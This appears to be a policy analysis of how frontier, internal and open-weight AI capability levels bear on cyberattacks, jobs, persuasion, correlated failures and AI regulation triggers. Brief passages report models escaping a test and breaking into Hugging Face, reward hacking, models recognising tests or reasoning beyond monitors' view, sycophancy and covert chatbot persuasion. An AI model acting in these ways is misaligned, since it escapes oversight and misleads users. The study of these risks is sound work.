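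Publishing a fix can also leave defenders with less time, because it reveals the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Once a fix is public, the defender's lead in finding flaws no longer helps, and safety depends on how quickly users install the update. These attacks did not require a frontier model, because the open-weight GLM-5.3 was good enough.

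Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, expects attackers to benefit more from AI than defenders in the short term because they can use it more freely. An attacker loses little if an agent makes a mistake on someone else's network, but a company that lets an agent change its own systems risks a mistake that shuts down its business. Chismon does not think automated defences are mature enough to rely on yet. That could change as agents become more dependable, so his argument is about the next few years.

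The balance will probably differ between targets. Large software companies have early access to the best models, staff who can act on the results and a way to update their customers' machines quickly, so they may be better off overall. Operators of old equipment have none of these advantages. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years and blames years of "tech on the cheap". For these organisations, replacing old systems may shorten the exposure more than access to a better model would.

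## Harms that depend on mass use

One attacker with a good enough model can do serious damage, but AI changes a country's employment or politics only through millions of users. As a rough guide,

total effect = people reached × uses per person × average effect of each use.

A better model directly raises only the last factor. Suppose a frontier agent saves a million professionals 10 hours each a week, and a free chatbot saves a billion people 5 minutes each. The agent saves 10 million hours a week and the chatbot saves 83 million. Doubling the agent's usefulness would save another 10 million hours, but one more minute per chatbot user would save almost 17 million.

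### Employment

Call centres should be among the first workplaces to show an effect, because the work is mostly conversation. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave customer support as the clearest example of a job category that was "totally, totally gone", according to HRD's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*.

The workforce data firm Revelio Labs found a much smaller change. Its *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) reports that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The best public models improved greatly over the same period, and nobody could have predicted the size of the decline from their benchmark scores.

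The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. Automation could explain it, but companies may also have moved jobs abroad. In the Philippines, contact centres and other outsourcing firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to industry association figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* puts the sector at 2 million workers in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2016. If both figures cover the same firms, employment grew by about 3% in 2025, slower than the average of about 7% a year since 2016.

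AI may even have created some of these jobs. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of a barrier. Cheaper customer service can also increase demand for it. If the total number of contacts grows by a factor of n and AI handles a fraction a of them, people handle n × (1 − a) times as many contacts as before. If AI handles 20%, total contacts would have to grow by 25% to keep everyone in work.

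*Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a human agent and pennies with AI. Yet some companies that dismissed their call-centre staff soon rehired them. The post attributes this to technology that was not ready and customers' strong preference for people. The capability that matters is therefore that of the system a company has installed. A weak system in every call centre and a strong one in a few could produce the same employment figures. To tell these two cases apart, a researcher would need to know what share of calls AI settles without human help at the companies that use it.

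Headcounts also omit the harm to workers who find new jobs at lower pay. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call-centre workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

Surveys of companies in all industries show a similar delay. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 80% of respondents thought AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% of organisations reported any gain in operating profit, according to ITPro. The share reporting a gain was 39% the year before, according to Silicon Canals, so it stayed essentially flat while the models on sale improved a great deal.

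This is good evidence that advances in frontier capability do not quickly lead more companies to profit from AI. It provides little information about how much the 37% gained, because the question only measures how many companies profited. A company may also benefit from AI without earning higher profits if competition forces it to pass the savings on to customers. All the answers are self-reported.

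The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), calls the signs of productivity gains in the United States "debatable and not large". David Deming of Harvard argued in a Hoover Institution (2025) interview that AI tools had already raised American labour productivity. Both could be right, because

gain for the whole economy ≈ share of work hours that use AI × gain in those hours.

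The expert panel's forecast starts with AI being used in 4.1% of work hours. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, the economy gains about 1%, which is hard to detect because productivity growth varies by at least that much from year to year. At the 18% the panel expects by 2030, the gain would be 4.5%, even if the models never improved. National productivity figures therefore can't show whether a small gain comes from weak models or from few people using them.

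### Public opinion

AI is already better than expert humans at changing people's minds in a text conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it with an AI or a person, and rated it again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth, it raised more than three times as much money for charity as canvassers did.

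AI's advantage over the debaters in persuading people came from the amount of information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

Five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. These participants had also agreed to conversations that few voters would seek out, with a median length of 14 minutes.

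*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment closer to everyday use. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, and the third used only the ordinary chatbot. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

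*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Laboratory experiments mostly measure acceptance. As an example of the first step, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted in the American midterm elections replied to its chatbot.

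A small effect on many people can outweigh a large effect on a few. If a campaign texts a million opponents of a policy and 1.7% reply, it has 17,000 conversations. If those conversations raise support by an average of 21 points, the campaign wins over about 3,600 people. A chatbot that covertly moves a million opponents by 1 point wins over 10,000. This calculation assumes that people outside the experiment respond as the participants did, and it ignores the effect fading over time. But it shows why 1 point is not negligible if a company with hundreds of millions of users pushes them all in the same direction.

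Tadepalli found little sign that AI had influenced the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, since polls can be wrong for many reasons and findings about advertisements may not apply to conversations with AI.

### Whether small models persuade as well

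A forecaster who tracks only the public frontier could miss persuasive models, because persuasiveness also depends on a model's later training and instructions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models with 76,977 people. They estimated that ten times as much training computation adds only 1.6 points of persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, and instructing a model to provide facts and evidence added 2.3 points.

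The researchers also improved Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough for a laptop. At each turn it wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the effect from about 6 points to 9, which is at least as large as the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

However, the second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations, so someone who wanted to run the whole system privately would need a downloadable replacement for it. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also still ahead, at almost 12 points. Frontier models have continued to improve since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven of them, taken together, outperformed standard campaign advertisements, which earlier research had not found.

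Frontier models therefore have an advantage of a few points, which a campaign using a weaker model can easily make up by reaching more people. For propagandists who run their own bots, the best capability level to track is that of the strongest open-weight model after training for persuasion. The evidence for small models comes from 2024 and 2025, so repeating the test with current ones would be valuable.

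For ordinary chatbot users, the safeguards on the default model can matter more than its capability. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI. Several frontier models could either strengthen or weaken belief in the theory. But GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies, and instructing models to provide only accurate information greatly reduced the harmful effect. A forecast based on capability alone would have missed both results.

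### Dependence on the same models

People who rely on one model can all be harmed by the same mistake at once. Suppose 1,000 companies use AI to apply new tax rules, and each company's AI misreads 1% of the rules. If the models' errors are unrelated, about 10 companies get any given rule wrong, and hardly ever more than 20. If all the companies use the same model, and it always gives the same answer, the average is still 10 companies per rule, but all 1,000 get the same 1% of rules wrong.

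Most real cases lie in between. For N users with error rate p, where ρ is the correlation between any two users' errors, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)).

In the example, this figure is about 3 with no correlation, 32 with a correlation of 0.1, and almost 100 when everyone shares a model. Even a weak correlation makes the worst cases much worse. Using different companies' models may not remove the correlation, because a distilled model can pick up its teacher's errors.

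A more capable model can reduce the average harm but make the worst case worse. If 1,000 companies switched from unrelated models to a single one with half the error rate, the average number of company failures would fall from 10 to 5, but each failure of the model would affect all of them at once.

Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, measured how AI advice can push many people in the same direction. In July 2026, they surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly chose some to talk with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The AI generally recommended spending less, and the advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending. Spending less may be sensible for one family, but if millions do it together, shops sell less and may lay off staff. An experiment of this size cannot show whether that would happen.

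Competition may not correct a shared flaw if users like it. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic chatbots endorsed people's beliefs almost 50% more than other people did. Users trusted and preferred these chatbots.

Customers can also lose a shared model all at once, as they did when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June. Companies that could switch quickly to another model were much less exposed.

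The most widely used models matter most for forecasting shared failures. A flaw in GPT-6 Luna, the default for free ChatGPT accounts since October, could affect far more people than the same flaw in the much more capable Claude Fable 5.2.

### Effects that come before use

Investors and employers act on what they expect AI to do, so a new model can affect people who have never used it. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value. Although R1 was not the most capable model, it alarmed investors because it suggested that strong models might need fewer chips.

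Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, describes two ways in which expectations about AI affect the economy. Hopes of future AI profits raise share prices, which leads shareholders to spend more. Companies also invest heavily now, especially in data centres, to be among the first to sell successful AI products. Thompson, in *How AI Conquered the US Economy*, attributes about 60% of the American stock market's growth over two years to AI-related companies.

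Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. Both effects depend largely on expected profits and are easier to detect than any productivity gain from using AI. The public frontier and developers' announcements may therefore predict investment and share prices better than typical deployed capability does.

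These effects can also reverse while models keep improving. The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026) argues that the over $650 billion the largest companies plan to invest in 2026 makes sense only if productivity rises across the businesses that buy their services. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of conference call on AI investment, productivity growth*, the economist Jessica Wachter uses investment data to estimate the productivity boom that such spending implies, but acknowledges that the companies could be wrong. In *What the AI Bubble Means for the Economy*, Baker reports that Furman has compared the AI boom to the technology bubble of the late 1990s.

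Expectations affect hiring too, though less than employers predict. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that the share of respondents reporting that AI reduced their workforce is about half the share who, a year earlier, had expected it to. The call centres that dismissed staff and then rehired them had acted before the technology was ready, and their workers lost income because of what managers believed AI could do.

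## Which quantity laws and company safety policies track

A safety rule needs a trigger, meaning an event or measurable quantity that brings it into effect. Existing triggers track different levels of capability, and the most common one measures an input to capability rather than capability itself.

| Trigger | Where it applies | What it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | An input to capability |
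| Release | Public reports under both state laws, detailed model reports in the EU | The public frontier |
| Internal use | Confidential summaries under both state laws | The internal frontier |
| Added risk compared with other models | Some company policies | The lead over rival and open-weight models |

### Training-compute thresholds

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. California and New York set their threshold at 10²⁶, the figure in an American executive order that has since lapsed. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such rules assume capability comes from ever larger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

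As training becomes more efficient, capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls tenfold in about 15 months. At that rate, a model that would have needed 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, when the governor signed the law in September 2025 would need only 10²⁵ around the start of 2027. Anthropic has urged legislators since June to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. By the start of 2027, that change would only restore the level of capability the law originally covered, and legislators would need to cut the threshold tenfold again by spring 2028.

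In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on the disclosure, adds Kaplan's prediction that a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any training run above 10²⁶ operations.

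backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training, but a commenter replies that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still be exceptions that exceeded 10²⁶. The state laws may therefore cover Anthropic's strongest models but miss slightly weaker ones.

California's SB 53, which uses a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, did not apply when OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, blames reliance on that threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

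Counting operations also treats all of them as equally useful. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which probably added reasoning training that used less than 10% as much computation as GPT-4o's pretraining. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose from 48% to 77%, whereas using the same computation for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. When a developer distills a model, the count usually leaves out the teacher's training. The developer could train a teacher with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, keep it internal, and sell a student trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which falls below the American threshold.

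Epoch AI still sees advantages in measuring computation. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, auditors can check the figure afterwards, and the measure means the same thing at every company. A threshold also doesn't have to predict capability precisely if it is only used to select models for closer examination. Kaplan's disclosure weakens this defence, because a threshold that misses frontier models no longer selects the right ones.

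A lower threshold covers more developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a limit of 10²⁵ operations would burden small companies and favour rich ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed limit, but Kaplan's disclosure four days later showed that this is far too high for most Claude models. Anthropic's proposal also applies only to large developers. McCandlish expects the proposal to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

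Even a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations would miss some models that matter for misuse. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but only after someone has noticed it.

### Duties that start at release

Both state laws require a developer to publish a transparency report before it makes a new frontier model available to a third party. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares these laws with the EU rules and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The federal bill would ban deploying models that break its rules, but it defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so a company could use a model internally for years without triggering the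 ban.

How a law defines release can shift the date a duty starts by months. Anthropic's selected partners got Claude Mythos Preview 63 days before the public got a model of that class. Partners are third parties, so a duty worded like the ones in California and New York would probably have started when the partners got access.

Models that are never released do not trigger these duties. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the ECI, while Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest it had released, scored 179.4. A public report on Fable 5.2 would not reveal this 6.9-point gap, which is almost one and a half times the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, released 84 days apart.

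### Government access before release

A US executive order of June 2026 moves the trigger slightly earlier. It calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and states that it creates no licensing requirement.

Lawfare argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, whatever the order is called. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June. It also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did so. A developer that has seen a rival lose its best product for 19 days has a strong reason to wait for approval.

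The argument against calling this licensing is that a licence makes release illegal until the government agrees. The order doesn't do this, and the government acted against Anthropic's models only after they had gone on sale. Whether developers wait matters more for forecasting release dates than the legal label does. The label still matters to developers, because a formal licensing system would normally have published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. The Information (November 2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not disclose how the framework operates. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many models it has delayed.

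If the review adds the full 30 days to the release gap, the public frontier falls about 1.2 ECI points further behind at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The added delay is shorter if the developer tests the model during the review. The review gives the government a month to warn defenders, but it comes too late to prevent accidents during internal use, and the 30 days never start for a model with no planned release.

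### Duties on internal use

California and New York also have rules for models that companies keep internal. The EU's rules consist of the AI Act and a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show they comply. The table follows Kwon and Casper's description of the rules in January 2026.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of internal use | Explicit, but "extensively" is undefined | Explicit, but "extensively" is undefined | Unclear, because research is exempt |
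| Regular information for regulators | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter | High-level safety framework |
| Detailed report on an unreleased model | No | No | No |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required even for unreleased models |
| Who decides when a change needs a new review | The developer | The developer | The developer |

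Research and use are hard to separate. A model that writes training code does useful work for the company and is also part of an experiment. The AI Act exempts research before a model goes on the market, yet it counts a company's "own use" as putting a system into service. The Code reduces this ambiguity because it calls for signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, but signatories define which risks are acceptable.

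Internal models also change between reports. Staff can connect a model to new tools or train it further every day, and a developer may judge each change too small to report even if they add up to a large one. Anthropic's new figures include separate internal models for August, September and November, so a quarterly summary could describe a model that staff had already replaced.

Regulators in New York and California receive summaries instead of the underlying test results, and they have no independent way to verify them. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their models. California has no register, but it protects employees who report dangers, which New York does not. The federal bill would let officials demand a model's weights, but Kwon and Casper point out that officials would already need to know which company to ask.

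Illinois will try to fill part of this gap. Its new law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A company that produces a stronger internal model every month or two would still produce several between audits.

### Company policies that compare risks

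Company policies mostly use tests of dangerous capabilities as triggers, as OpenAI did when it rated Astra's hacking ability "Critical". Some policies also consider what other developers have released. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

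Anthropic's policy in 2025 had a similar exception because Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. Companies revise these policies often, so a forecaster should check the current version before relying on a clause.

These policies judge a release by

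added risk = risk if the company releases the model − risk if it does not.

If attackers can already download an equally good model, a new model may add almost no risk, and strict safeguards would inconvenience honest users without stopping many attackers. The safety decision therefore depends partly on the open-weight lag. If a safeguard prevents harm h each month until attackers have an open-weight alternative, and the lag is L months, its benefit is about h × L. A lag of seven months makes the safeguard 75% more valuable than a lag of four.

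The choice of test can decide whether a developer relaxes its safeguards. Kimi K3 caught up with Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network by the loosest standard, but was far behind the leading American models on ExploitBench. A developer that considered only the network could conclude that comparable hacking ability was already available and relax its safeguards, while the ExploitBench results would support keeping them. A policy of this kind therefore needs to name its tests in advance and use the most dangerous ability rather than an average.

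Small additions to risk can also accumulate. Suppose every developer may release any model that adds less than half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Ten releases could add almost five points without anyone breaking the rule. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the least careful developer gradually sets the standard for everyone. A limit on total risk would prevent this, but a single company cannot enforce one on its rivals.

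### Delays before internal use and access for outsiders

Several newer proposals directly address the gap between insiders and everyone else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and set out principles for legislation in a sequel two months later. Mowshowitz (2026) lists these principles in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They include giving evaluators the same kind of access as employees and setting a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

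One form of speed limit is a pause between the end of a model's training and its first use in AI research. According to 机器之心, Amodei has suggested a pause of several days for safety tests. The loss of progress would be small. Suppose a company trains a better model every 45 days, each model makes research 20% faster than the last one did, and staff must wait 10 days before using it. Research would then be a sixth slower for 10 of every 45 days, which reduces total progress by about 4%.

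A pause this short gives evaluators time but hardly slows the company. A longer one slows it more but leaves a stronger model unused, so research would speed up suddenly if the rule lapsed or the company broke it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call this stored potential an overhang in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Anthropic has also delayed an earlier stage, postponing the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Delaying pretraining avoids leaving a model unused, although other research can continue in the meantime.

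Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, who could test the strongest internal models before release. METR spent eleven weeks embedded at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Giving more people access also gives spies more potential targets.

Outside safety researchers would have no lag if they got access to the internal model on the same day as staff. A more radical proposal would extend this access to researchers at rival companies, so that nobody gained a lead from a private research model. Companies would then have less reason to race to build one. In the short term, however, trailing companies would speed up and could distill the model. Regulators would also have to stop companies from offering a weakened version or charging a prohibitive price.

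### Public reports on computing

A rule could also limit how much computing power goes into making models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish how they divide their computing power, for example every two weeks. A company would log the hours each job runs on its chips, convert them to a common unit, and classify each job by whether it improves capabilities. An outside auditor would check the result.

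In one of the proposal's examples, a company uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. In another, a company that is slowing down uses 20% and 51%. With the same chips, the second company could serve about 2.7 times as much customer demand. The proposal could therefore slow the internal frontier and let typical users have better models by easing the shortage of chips.

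Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that many cases are unclear. To expose false labels, each report would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had not classified as capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the computing classified this way were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be 45%, and an auditor would still have to recognise that the project was mislabelled.

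Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail if companies had strong reasons to cheat, for instance by using outside computing power or labeling capabilities work as safety research. With extra checks, they expect to keep the error to about 6%. The drawbacks include detailed logging, auditor access to sensitive code, and public information that rivals could use. The company would also keep the chips, so it could move them back into research and cause a burst of progress.

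### Limits on pretraining loss

A limit could apply even before a model is ready for internal use. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's pretraining loss for models back to GPT-3.5 and proposed using it as a shared measure. Loss shows how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th of N tokens that actually appeared, then

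loss = −(1 / N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which is about the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so they can get evidence of a stronger model before anyone uses it.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects transformative new capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. He wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732. If the recent trend continued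 from there, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four, which would leave little time to negotiate a limit.

Companies' figures are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word. If two models predict a passage equally well but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the second model's loss per token is 23% lower. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would solve this problem.

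Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, partly because it doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is much more capable. Three Claude Sonnet models have the same loss of 0.279, but their scores on this scale range from 130 to 140.5.

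Kaplan also objects that a company can make its loss look worse with almost no effect on sales, because customers don't pay for low loss. To make a finished model look worse on capability tests, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be very capable but would have infinite perplexity. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

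The most serious safety objection is that a limit would push developers towards smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning. Flawed rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may explain its lower score. Better base models also carry a risk, because they can do more reasoning without writing it down where people can monitor it.

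Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues support a loss limit despite its faults, but want it to restrict new training methods too. Otherwise, companies would keep discovering methods they could not yet use, and if those methods leaked or the limit were relaxed, all that progress would be released at once.

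Any limit that binds only American developers also affects the open-weight lag. If closed models stopped improving for six weeks and other developers carried on as before, the lag would shrink by six weeks. It would probably shrink by less, because developers that rely on distillation would also slow down. A stop of about four months could eliminate the lag, and policies that compare risks would then let companies relax their safeguards. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.
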